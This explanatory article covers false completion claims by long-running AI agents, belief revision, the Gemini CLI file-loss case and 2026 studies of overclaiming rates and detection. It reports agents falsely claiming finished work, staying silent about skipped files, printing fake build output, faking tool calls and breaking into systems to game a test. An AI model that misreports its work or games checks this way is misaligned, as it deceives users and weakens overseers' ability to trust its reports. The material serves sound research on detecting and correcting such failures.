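# Retracting False Completion Claims in Long-Running AI Agents: Truth Maintenance, Belief Revision, Memory and Plans

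## What a false completion claim is and how later work comes to rest on it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Agents can work for hours and across many sessions, and they record what they have finished as they go. A completion claim is an agent's statement, in a report, a memory or a plan, that a piece of work is done or a check has passed. The claim is false if the state of the world or the agent's own records contradict it, whatever the agent intended. Retracting it means no longer treating it as established and reconsidering whatever the agent concluded or did because of it.

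Most of the difficulty with a false completion claim comes from the later work that relies on it. An agent usually records a step as finished so it can start the next one, and it does the next step assuming the record is correct. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on the general problem of how to give up a belief along with everything that depends on it.

### The loop and its closing message

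A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A program around it, called a harness, makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can run for hundreds of calls, and it ends when the model returns a message without requesting another. That message is typically a completion claim, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

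Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass. The test results one step earlier in the transcript support this completion claim. But the loop would have ended the same way if the model had skipped the second test run and made the same claim, because any response without a tool call ends the loop, and nothing in the basic loop checks the claim against the results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls it crucial that agents get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, and warns that errors can compound.

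When the user replies, Codex includes its closing message in the new prompt with the rest of the conversation, so the completion claim becomes part of the input to the next task.

### What survives when the context runs out

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text (counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words) that one call can take in and produce. Long tasks overflow it, so Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that stands in for it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the same technique and also recommends a milder one, clearing old tool results, on the grounds that an agent seldom needs the raw output of a call it made long ago.

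Compaction is a problem for completion claims because it can remove the raw output, which is the evidence, while keeping the model's sentence about it. AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Lance Martin of Anthropic, gives a small example in which a tool result records a failed test but the compacted summary keeps only the information that tests ran. One remedy is to store the full history outside the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such a log of everything that happened in a session, from which the harness can fetch old events. The agent can then recover the evidence, provided that something prompts it to look.

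Agents also write things down on purpose. An external memory is a store outside the context window, often just a file of notes, that the agent reads back later. A plan or task list records the steps of a job and which of them are finished. Each ticked item is a completion claim, often with no reason recorded. These notes let an agent resume a job after its context is gone, but they also preserve mistakes. In an example from Martin's talk, an agent playing Pokémon saved a wrong note about its location and fell through a trapdoor. With that note in memory, it fell through in all five attempts.

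An agent has the least evidence of what was done when it receives work from another agent. In a post about building applications with long-running agents, Anthropic describes clearing the context window entirely and starting a fresh agent with a file that sets out the state of the work and the next steps. A lead agent may also delegate parts of a job to sub-agents, each of which can use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. In both cases, the receiving agent sees only an account of the work by the agent that did it. Anthropic's post also reports that agents grading their own work tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre.

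### What counts as false

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compares agents' claims with what actually happened. An airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. Advani calls this false success and points out that it spreads unnoticed because a case that looks resolved does not attract attention the way a crash does.

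Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, use a different standard, the agent's own execution record. They give each run two scores of 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the record supports that the agent completed the task as instructed, and the second is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. A run is unfaithful when the report scores 1 and the record scores 0. For example, a run is unfaithful if the agent could not open the required file and used another source, or guessed, without saying so. If the agent disclosed this, the run counts as faithful. Xu and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the agent intended to deceive, which seems right, since the repair work is the same either way.

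An agent's silence about unfinished work is a borderline case. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) takes runs in which an agent covered only some of the files and sorts them into admissions (the agent disclosed the gap), omissions (it gave no sign of the gap) and overclaims (it explicitly claimed full coverage). An overclaim is always a false completion claim, but an omission is one only if the report as a whole implies that the agent finished the job.

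### Ten thousand orders

Suppose an agent has to move a company's 10,000 orders from an old database table to a new one, and runs a script to copy them. Only 9,400 orders arrive, but the script returns exit code 0, which conventionally means that a program ended without an error. A script that skips rows it cannot read would behave like this. The agent then reasons as follows.

| Label | Content | Rests on |
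|---|---|---|
| R | The script returned exit code 0 | The tool result |
| V | A row count shows a gap between the tables | Nothing yet; nobody has counted |
| M | The script copied all the orders | R, and the absence of V |
| B | The billing job may read the new table | M |
| D | The agent may drop (permanently delete) the old table | M |
| L | A separate check of the ledger agrees with the monthly total | The ledger |
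| T | The monthly total is right | B, and separately L |

T can be true even though orders are missing, for instance if all 600 date from earlier months. Based on these beliefs, the agent switches the billing job to the new table, drops the old table, and tells the user that the migration is complete. Then somebody counts the rows and finds V.

By Advani's standard, the agent's report is a false success because the database is 600 orders short, but by the standard in *MCAIR* it arguably passes, since the only evidence in the execution record was an exit code that indicated success. *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) separates honesty (the speaker believes what it asserts) from truth, and calls an honest falsehood like M an "erroneous truth". In this scheme, such a statement never becomes a lie later, but it raises the question of what the speaker owes the listener once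 the speaker learns that the statement was false.

### Four different failures

In the example as told, M was false when the agent recorded it, and a row count then would have shown the error.

M could also have been true when it was written. Suppose all 10,000 orders reached the new table, but customers kept placing orders in the old one for another day before the billing job moved over. The new table is now incomplete and M is out of date. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, study failures of this sort, in which an agent remembers that a software library passed verification, somebody later revokes a signing key that the library depends on, and the agent publishes the library anyway, relying on the old record. An expired claim needs less drastic correction than one that was never true, because it is still correct about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues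 (2026), in *PACMI*, cite this as a reason to keep the text of a superseded record and change only its status, so that the record can still answer questions about the past.

A completion claim can also be true but poorly supported. Suppose all 10,000 orders arrived, so the database needs no fixing, but the agent's only evidence for M is the exit code. If an engineer then discovers that the script always returns 0, M loses its support but is still true. The sensible response is to count the rows, not to announce that the migration failed. Advani discusses a related case from other researchers, "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the right end state by a procedure that broke the rules.

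The remaining failure happens after somebody has noticed the problem. The agent changes M to "9,400 of 10,000 orders copied" but leaves B and D as they were. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. An assistant has recorded that a user is free on Friday afternoon, has concluded that a review at 3pm is feasible, and is about to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This directly contradicts only the first record, so a system that corrects only that record will still book the review. They call correcting the contradicted record direct revision, and dealing with everything downstream cascade revision.

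### Four tasks

Any method for retracting M has to detect that M is false, find what depends on it, decide which of those things are still valid, and correct what the agent has already done or told people.

Detection requires evidence from outside the agent's account. Rereading the transcript will not expose M, because the transcript contains an exit code of 0 and a sentence that agrees with it. A person or another program has to check the tables. A second agent can do this, though Anthropic's post on long-running agents reports mixed results. In early runs, the evaluator agent found real problems, then reasoned them away and approved the work.

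Finding a claim's dependents means following reasons, because wording is a poor guide. D, the permission to drop the old table, depends on M but mentions neither copying nor the script. "The old table holds 10,000 orders" shares much more vocabulary with M but does not depend on it. *TRACE* (2026) makes the same distinction with a travel plan. A later conversation about trains does not invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old one. The agent needs dependency links, which are stored connections from each record to whatever it rests on. Following the links onward from M gives its cascade, which consists of B, D and T, and the actions the agent took because of them. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends storing the source, object, version and reason behind each claim. It also recommends carrying forward checks that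 failed in earlier rounds, so that unfinished repairs are not forgotten.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues state that only records reachable from the failed claim through dependency links can need revision, and often only some of those do. B and D had no support except M, so the agent should retract them. T loses B's support but keeps L's, so it stands as long as L is really independent. If the ledger check took its figures from the new table, it has the same gap as the billing job, and the agent should retract T too. Their method therefore doesn't count support that runs through the failed claim or is circular. Retracting too much makes the agent repeat checks that were valid.

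The repair depends on what each action was and when V turned up. If someone had counted the rows before the agent dropped the old table, withdrawing D would have been enough to save it. Once the table is gone, the agent can only compensate, which means taking a new action to offset one it cannot erase. It can restore the old table from a backup, if there is one, and copy the 600 orders across. It can then point the billing job back at the restored table, but it may also have to correct bills that have already gone out.

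The message to the user is also an action, and in Icard and colleagues' model a speaker cannot undo an assertion. What it asserted at the first step remains among its actions at the second, and it can only add a new utterance telling the listener that the earlier one was false. They prove that a speaker never has to make this correction if the duty of honesty applies to each statement only when the speaker makes it. So they add a second duty, not to let a listener go on believing what the speaker no longer believes. In their example, a legal assistant tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. A correction in time saves the appeal. Once the 15 days are over, the assistant no longer has to correct the claim under a theory that counts only consequences, but it still does under the added duty. A correction could also come too late for the user with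 the missing orders, who may let the backups expire after hearing that the migration is complete.

### Why deleting M is not enough

Deleting M from the agent's memory requires that somebody has already detected the falsehood, and it performs none of the other three tasks. B and D are separate records with their own text, so they remain. If the old table still exists and a later session looks up whether the agent may drop it, the search returns D and the agent drops the table. Deleting M also removes the only record that connected B, D and T, so the agent can no longer tell that B has lost its only support while T has another. The billing job still reads 9,400 orders, and the user still believes what the agent reported.

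Even M itself may come back. R is still in the log, so unless the agent has stored V, a later session can read the exit code and draw the same conclusion again. Copies of M probably also remain in a compacted summary, a ticked item in the plan or a handover file.

A more thorough fix is to start over. UT Austin's *Implementing Retraction*, a short teaching page, describes how to do this for a database of propositions. The system empties the database, restores everything the user had asserted except the retracted proposition, and derives the rest again. This works for beliefs, and the only drawback the page gives is inefficiency, since most retractions affect very little. It suggests instead storing what each proposition was derived from and checking only the propositions that depend on the retracted one. An agent that starts over could have to redo hours of work and repeat every check. Starting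 over also doesn't undo the agent's actions, so the old table would still be gone and the user would still be misinformed.

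## The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line coding agent, had destroyed a folder of his files. By his account, the agent tried to create a new folder and did not detect that this had failed. It then moved his files one after another to the nonexistent folder, so each file overwrote the one before. News sites and incident databases repeated his account as a case of permanent damage caused by a false belief.

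Gupta later found the files in the root of his C: drive, where the agent had put them by mistake. The agent had therefore made two false claims during the session. It first reported that the files were in the new folder, which is an ordinary false completion claim. It then said it had lost them, and this second claim has proved much harder to retract.

### The session

Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025) reported that Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and that he described himself as a "curious PM" (product manager), not a developer. He published a write-up, filed the problem as issue 4586 on Gemini CLI's GitHub page, and attached a text file of the session. Readers on the technology forum Hacker News examined the commands closely, and the site frontpage has a copy of their discussion.

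Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in to "AI CLI experiments" and to move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent could not rename the folder while running in it, so it proposed creating the new folder first and then moving everything. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `mkdir` creates a folder and `..` means the folder one level up, here the desktop. The command returned no error, so the agent assumed the folder existed.

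It then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. On Windows the asterisk matches files but not sub-folders, so the sub-folders were still there when the agent listed the project folder again, and it moved them individually. According to LatestLY, it told Gupta that it had created the folder and moved everything. Gupta found no new folder on his desktop, and the old one was empty. When he asked the agent to put the files back, it tried to move them out of the missing folder, then gave up and admitted that it had failed.

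| Label | What the agent believed, did or told the user | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| F | The new folder exists on the desktop | `mkdir` gave no error |
| Move 1 | Move the top-level files into it | F |
| Later moves | Move each sub-folder into it | F |
| Report | Everything is in the new folder | F and all the moves |
| Undo | Move everything back out of it | F |
| Confession | The files are lost | F is false, and a search of the project folder found nothing |

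Each move depends directly on F and none depends on an earlier move, so retracting F puts all of them in question at once, along with the report. The undo is the oddest entry, because the agent was still issuing commands that assumed F after the user had told it that F was false.

### Why the overwriting story fails

The explanation in Gupta's write-up depends on how the Windows `move` command handles a missing destination folder. If the folder exists, the file goes into it. If nothing of that name exists, `move` uses the last part of the path as the file's new name, as Linux's `mv` does. So `move notes.txt ..\project`, with no folder named "project", leaves a file named "project" one level up. Each further file moved to the same destination would then replace the one before it, leaving only the last.

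Overwriting cannot be what happened to Gupta's files. His agent used a wildcard, and two commenters in the frontpage thread say that `move` with several files and no destination folder stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third says that Windows creates the missing folder instead. In either case, no file overwrites another. Windows also asks for confirmation before replacing a file, unless the command runs from a batch file. Finally, overwriting would have left one file named "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, but a commenter looked for it in the command output and did not find it.

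The best evidence is the listing after the first move, which showed sub-folders but no files, so the files had gone somewhere. If a wildcard move to a missing folder aborts, the destination existed and `mkdir` had worked. One commenter reasoned that the files must still exist, perhaps in the root folder. Another quoted a later comment by Gupta on issue 4586, in which he apologised for the alarm and wrote that he had found the files in the root of the C: drive after a deeper search. He still thought the bug was valid, though "not nearly as severe".

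The destination may have ended up at the root of the drive because of how programs pass quotation marks to the Windows command prompt. GitHub's *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"* (2026), a code change in an unrelated project, describes how Node.js, the software that Gemini CLI also runs on, puts a backslash before each inner quotation mark, and the command prompt reads that backslash as part of the path. Gupta's destination would then become `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`. A Windows path that begins with a backslash starts at the root of the drive, and `..` cannot go above the root, so the folder would land directly under C:.

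Something similar seems to have happened to a user of the coding tool Cursor, who reported in *Cursor Deleted my D Drive* that a command to remove one folder with a quoted name had started deleting from the root of the drive. This explanation of the Gemini loss is an inference from similar cases, though, and does not by itself explain why Gemini's attempts to move the files back failed.

### Reading back after a write

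A WinBuzzer article, listed in the AI Incident Database as *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), repeats Gupta's main recommendation that after changing something, an agent should read the result back and compare it with what it intended. The advice is good even though the diagnosis behind it was wrong, but the corrected facts change which reads would have helped.

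Checking the exit code would not have. If `mkdir` created a folder in the wrong place, it succeeded and presumably returned 0.

The agent did list the project folder after the first move, and it concluded from the sub-folders it saw that it had more to move. That listing covered only the source. An empty source folder is evidence that the files have left, but it doesn't show whether they arrived, went astray or were destroyed, so the agent has to check the destination to verify a move.

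A single command, `dir ..`, run straight after `mkdir` to list the desktop, would have shown that F was false before any file had moved. Looking up the new folder by name is a weaker check, because a check is most useful when it locates the result differently from the write. If the quotation marks did garble the path, a read using the same quoted path could have been garbled too, found the folder under C:, and seemed to confirm F.

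Gemini CLI repeatedly told Gupta that it could only see and interact with files inside the project folder, but its shell commands wrote outside it. An agent cannot verify writes to places it cannot read, so a sensible rule would be to refuse to make them or to ask the user to check the result.

An easier safeguard is to build the check into the action. If the destination ends in a backslash, `move` accepts only an existing folder. When a commenter tried this with a missing folder, the command failed with a path-not-found error and moved nothing. Each move would then test the part of F that concerns the folder's existence, but it would not detect a folder in the wrong place.

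Some checks do not examine the actual state of the system. Another commenter describes an agent that could not get a program to build, so it ran a command that only printed "Built successfully!" In the transcript, the output looks like a tool result.

### When the agent finds out

The overwriting story is still a useful worked example of timing, because files would be overwritten this way if an agent moved them one at a time to a missing folder with no confirmation prompt. Suppose there are *n* files.

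If the agent retracts F before the first move, it has nothing to repair. Between the first move and the second, one file has the wrong name and sits one level up, and renaming it restores everything. The second move destroys the first file. After *k* moves, *k* − 1 files are gone, one has the wrong name, and *n* − *k* are untouched. Retracting F at that point saves the untouched files and the misnamed one, but the agent can recover the lost files only from a copy made beforehand.

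With 50 files to move, an agent that finds the error after the first move has lost nothing, but one that finds it after the last has lost 49. The loss grows because the agent keeps taking irreversible actions based on the same false belief.

Gupta's actual session had fewer stopping points, because one wildcard command moved all the top-level files together. If the agent had checked the desktop after that command, it would have left the sub-folders where they were and had one batch of stray files to find. If it had checked after the last move, it would have had more to bring back, but everything would have been intact and recoverable as long as someone could work out where it went.

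Backups give an agent more time to discover an error while it is still easy to undo. In the frontpage thread, one programmer quotes a session in which Anthropic's Claude tried to remove an unused function and deleted the whole source file. The model noticed at once and ran an undo command in the version control system. The programmer calls it the wrong command, but it worked because the agent's instructions required it to save a version after every terminal command. Gupta's agent had no such instruction, and it tried to undo its changes with more moves that depended on F.

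### The confession

The agent's last message began "I have failed you completely and catastrophically". The agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful, and that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. It said it could not search outside the project folder and concluded, "I cannot find your files. I have lost your data."

The agent's response was partly a proper retraction. It gave up F, followed the links to the moves, and withdrew its report that they had worked. But it did this only after all the moves and a failed undo, when the user had already done the checking.

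The rest contains two errors. The agent had evidence only that the folder was not on the desktop, but it claimed that `mkdir` had failed, although the command had apparently succeeded. It then went from saying it could not find the files to saying it had lost them, one sentence after explaining that it was not allowed to look in most of the places where they might be. It no longer had reason to think the files were safe, but that did not show they were gone. A message supported by the evidence would have told Gupta that the files had left the project folder and had not arrived where intended, and that he should search the whole drive for one of them by name.

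A commenter in *Another AI fail*, a forum discussion of the case, objected at the time that the explanation made no sense. He asked how the files' location could be unknown if the agent had a log of its commands. The objection is fair, but the log holds the path the agent requested, and the files seem to have ended up at a different one.

People disagree about whether such explanations have any value. One Hacker News commenter argues that a model asked why it did something can only role-play a human answer. Another replies that the model can at least reread its context, which may include output that the user never saw. The Gemini confession offers some evidence for both views. The agent correctly worked out from the record that the files were not where it had reported, but it also gave a cause and a consequence that the record did not support. Icard and colleagues' second duty requires a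 speaker to correct what it no longer believes. The agent did correct its earlier report, but it made another false claim in doing so.

### What came to rest on it

Gupta believed the confession. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and that AI had helped him analyse the failure. In his later comment, he blamed Gemini's responses and the analysis by Gemini and Claude for sending him down "a bad rabbit hole".

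Others then relied on Gupta's account. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* repeated Mashable's report that only the last file survived, and noted that Google had not responded to Mashable by publication. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, cites a single news report and lists the files as permanently deleted, though it links to issue 4586, where Gupta posted his correction. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) mentions "irreversible data loss", and the OECD's monitor gives the loss of user code as a reason for its classification. The story had changed by the time of *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum that appears to retell it. The poster said the agent had deleted the folder without permission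 and hinted at a grudge against a competitor, but later admitted that it had happened on somebody else's machine.

People made the same mistake here that the agent made during the session. Someone corrected the original claim at its source, but nobody updated the records derived from it. All of these reports also trace back to one write-up, so they rest on a single person's account, which he has since changed.

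The correction is one man's report about his own computer, as quoted by another commenter, and it does not establish how the files reached the root of the drive. The main reason to accept it is that it fits the command output much better than the account that the files were overwritten.

Vendors can do better than this when they investigate. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while running in Codex. OpenAI examined several cases and found a common mechanism. The deletions mostly happened when users gave the agent full access with no sandbox. The model would try to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to use it for temporary files, and then delete the real home folder by mistake. Gupta's session can show how a false claim about a folder spreads through later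 commands, but a single case can't be used to estimate how often agents make such claims.

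## How often agents report work they have not done

Three studies from 2026 counted false or unsupported reports across hundreds or thousands of agent runs. Their headline rates range from 3% to 80%, largely because each study counted something different.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes OverclaimBench, a test suite built by Tara Research. In each of its five tasks, an agent was asked to review a folder of files, for example to vet a collection of mathematical proofs or to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. The files fit inside every model's context window, so any agent could have read all of them. The prompt also asked the agent to report how it scoped its review.

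The team ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched each transcript for text from the files and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its sub-agents. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%).

A judge model received the list of missed files and sorted those 774 reports. In 409 of them the agent falsely claimed a full review, in 213 it gave no sign that it had missed files, and in 152 it admitted that it had. The team calls the first two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading.

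The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never simply stayed silent about a gap, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it said nothing about the gap in another 54.

The team had also planted between one and four defects in each folder. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Unread files explain most of the difference. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

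In a further 1,200 runs, the team tested delegation by either requiring six Claude and GPT models to use sub-agents or forbidding it. Requiring sub-agents increased the share of runs that covered every file. But among the runs that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. In 50.3% of the incomplete delegated reviews, the agent claimed full coverage.

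The team made the folders large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% is not a rate for agent work in general.

### Closing messages compared with a database

Advani analysed runs that others had published for two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, a retailer or a telecom company, and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the closing message, using lists of phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. By this method, the agent falsely reported success in 616 of the failed runs (35.6%).

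False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks, slightly more in retail, and only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can independently check the state of the system, which may expose a false "all fixed" before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since tau2-bench has just one domain of this kind and it produced 15 false successes. The rate also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasoned at length about why its action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

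In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. Some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a verdict. Advani excluded two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

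### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from everyday work. They sampled one report per session from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs, and compared 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that came before. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim and that 100 of those contained more than one.

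A claim is unfaithful in this sense if the records contradict it or don't fully support it, so some unfaithful claims may be true.

Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) was tracking a branch in a contributor's separate copy. In another, the agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. Both agents had done real work and run real checks, which makes the false part of their reports hard to spot. The other claims, many of which were not about completion, included wrong counts, edits credited to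 the wrong part of a program, and mistaken explanations of bugs.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Two larger studies of real sessions produced different figures again, partly from the same SWE-chat logs.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported the status of its own work. Because the percentage is a share of these episodes only, it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

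Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, counted only severe cases and found that agents misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of integration tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. The 2% is compatible with Yang and colleagues' 37.24% because they counted any unfaithful claim, even a wrong number of files.

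| Source | Counted out of | What counts | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | 774 reviews that missed a file | A false claim of full coverage, or silence about the gap | File text that reached the agent | 80.4% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 1,730 failed runs | A closing message asserting an action that did not happen | Final database | 35.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | 1,879 failed runs with a verdict | A status of "success" | Tests of the apps' final state | 75.8% |
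| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | Conversation and tool records | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 developer complaints | Misreported status of the agent's own work | The developer's objection | 22.58% |
| Zhang | 8,600 sessions | Severe misrepresentation of success | Session transcripts | About 2% |

These rates depend heavily on the denominator. Most tau2-bench runs succeeded, so 35.6% of failures is 6.2% of all runs. The 80.4% from OverclaimBench falls to 54.6% when all its runs are counted. Even with the same denominator, the two rates would measure different things, since an agent can read every file and still draw a false conclusion, or skip files and still get the database right.

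It is also unclear whether the problem is growing. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting made up a rising share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but complaints per user message fell, so false reports may not have become more common. The rise in share was statistically significant only when they pooled all sessions, not within code editors or command-line tools separately. Command-line sessions have more misreporting and mostly come from the later months, so part of the rise may reflect a change in which tools people use.

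### What a check needs to see

Agents seldom retract a claim until someone questions it. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in 1,504 of their episodes, which cover all kinds of complaint. The agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99% of these and after the developer objected in 91.49%.

Advani tested whether another model could read an agent's transcript and judge whether the task had succeeded. Across five judge models and several prompts on tau2-bench, no combination had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Giving the judge the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not help.

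Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three of the judges rated transcripts with phrases like "has been processed" as more complete than transcripts that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened. Real and false successes both tend to end with such phrases, so the phrases can't be used to tell them apart. Closing language is probably only part of the explanation, because removing the closing message improved the best judge's score only from 0.576 to 0.640.

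Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but that result is much weaker evidence. That test compared false successes with honestly reported failures. Neither kind of run had completed its task, so a judge that always answered correctly would rate them alike and score about 0.5.

A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review, it caught 72% of false successes, against 13% for the best judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. It needs only the text of the run and labelled examples from the same kind of work. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 or less when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks. The classifier can help choose which runs a person should check, but it cannot tell whether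 a refund went through because it has no access to the database.

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, checks a report claim by claim. It needs the complete report and the record of the work that preceded it. For each checkable statement, it looks for the relevant part of the record and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its checks are guided by the kinds of error in the 339 admitted claims. For example, it checks whether a test result belongs to the version that the report names.

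On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector flagged 87% of the unfaithful ones (recall), and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful (precision). F1 combines recall and precision, and FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, was 93.06%. Given the same records and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60% of them and had a macro-F1 of 80.42%.

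The record is necessary here but does not by itself explain the result, because the simpler method and most of Advani's judges had it too. Those judges were older models, and they had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, which is harder than deciding whether the record supports one sentence. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

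A check against the record cannot recover what the record leaves out. In the migration example, FaithDetector might flag the agent's claim as unsupported, but it could not find the missing orders. Whoever designs the check must also decide how strict to make it. FaithDetector flagged one agent's claim that an install command had generated a file, because no later step confirmed that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim as a normal effect of the command. Gemini CLI made a similar inference about its new folder, and in that case the stricter standard would have been right.

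The agent must also be unable to alter the record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents trying to game a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

A check can also compare the report with the actual state of the world. In *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), simulated household robots must end each task with a report, which a program compares with the hidden state of the simulated house. Two of the models reached the goal in about 40% of episodes, but one both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1% of episodes and the other in only 17.4%, often because it carried on without ever declaring the task finished. Finishing a task and recognizing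 that it is finished seem to be partly separate abilities. Outside a simulator, someone has to write such a check for each task.

### After a user objects

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the agent's false or unsupported report to the last work on the problem. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns, 35 tool calls and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and under six minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, against 17.90% in a comparison sample. In every case the user noticed the problem and the agent conceded it, so the figures don't measure the effects of claims that went unchallenged.

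In one of them, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent recounted, got 10, and corrected the total in the project's state file as well as in the conversation. The correction then reached the main branch through a pull request.

This evidence covers only the false claim and its copy. Yang and colleagues did not look for decisions based on a false claim, and they leave that question for future work. OverclaimBench covers nothing after the final report, and Advani's analysis stops at the end of the run.

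None of these studies measured how far a false completion claim spreads. Tang and colleagues came closest. They found that when a session had a visible problem of any kind, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% when the earlier session had none. Misreporting also tended to recur from one session to the next. But adjacent sessions share a codebase and usually a developer, which could explain these patterns, and Tang and colleagues did not connect any later error to an earlier claim.

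### What developers disclose

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what problems they found. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* quotes several from 2026. Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

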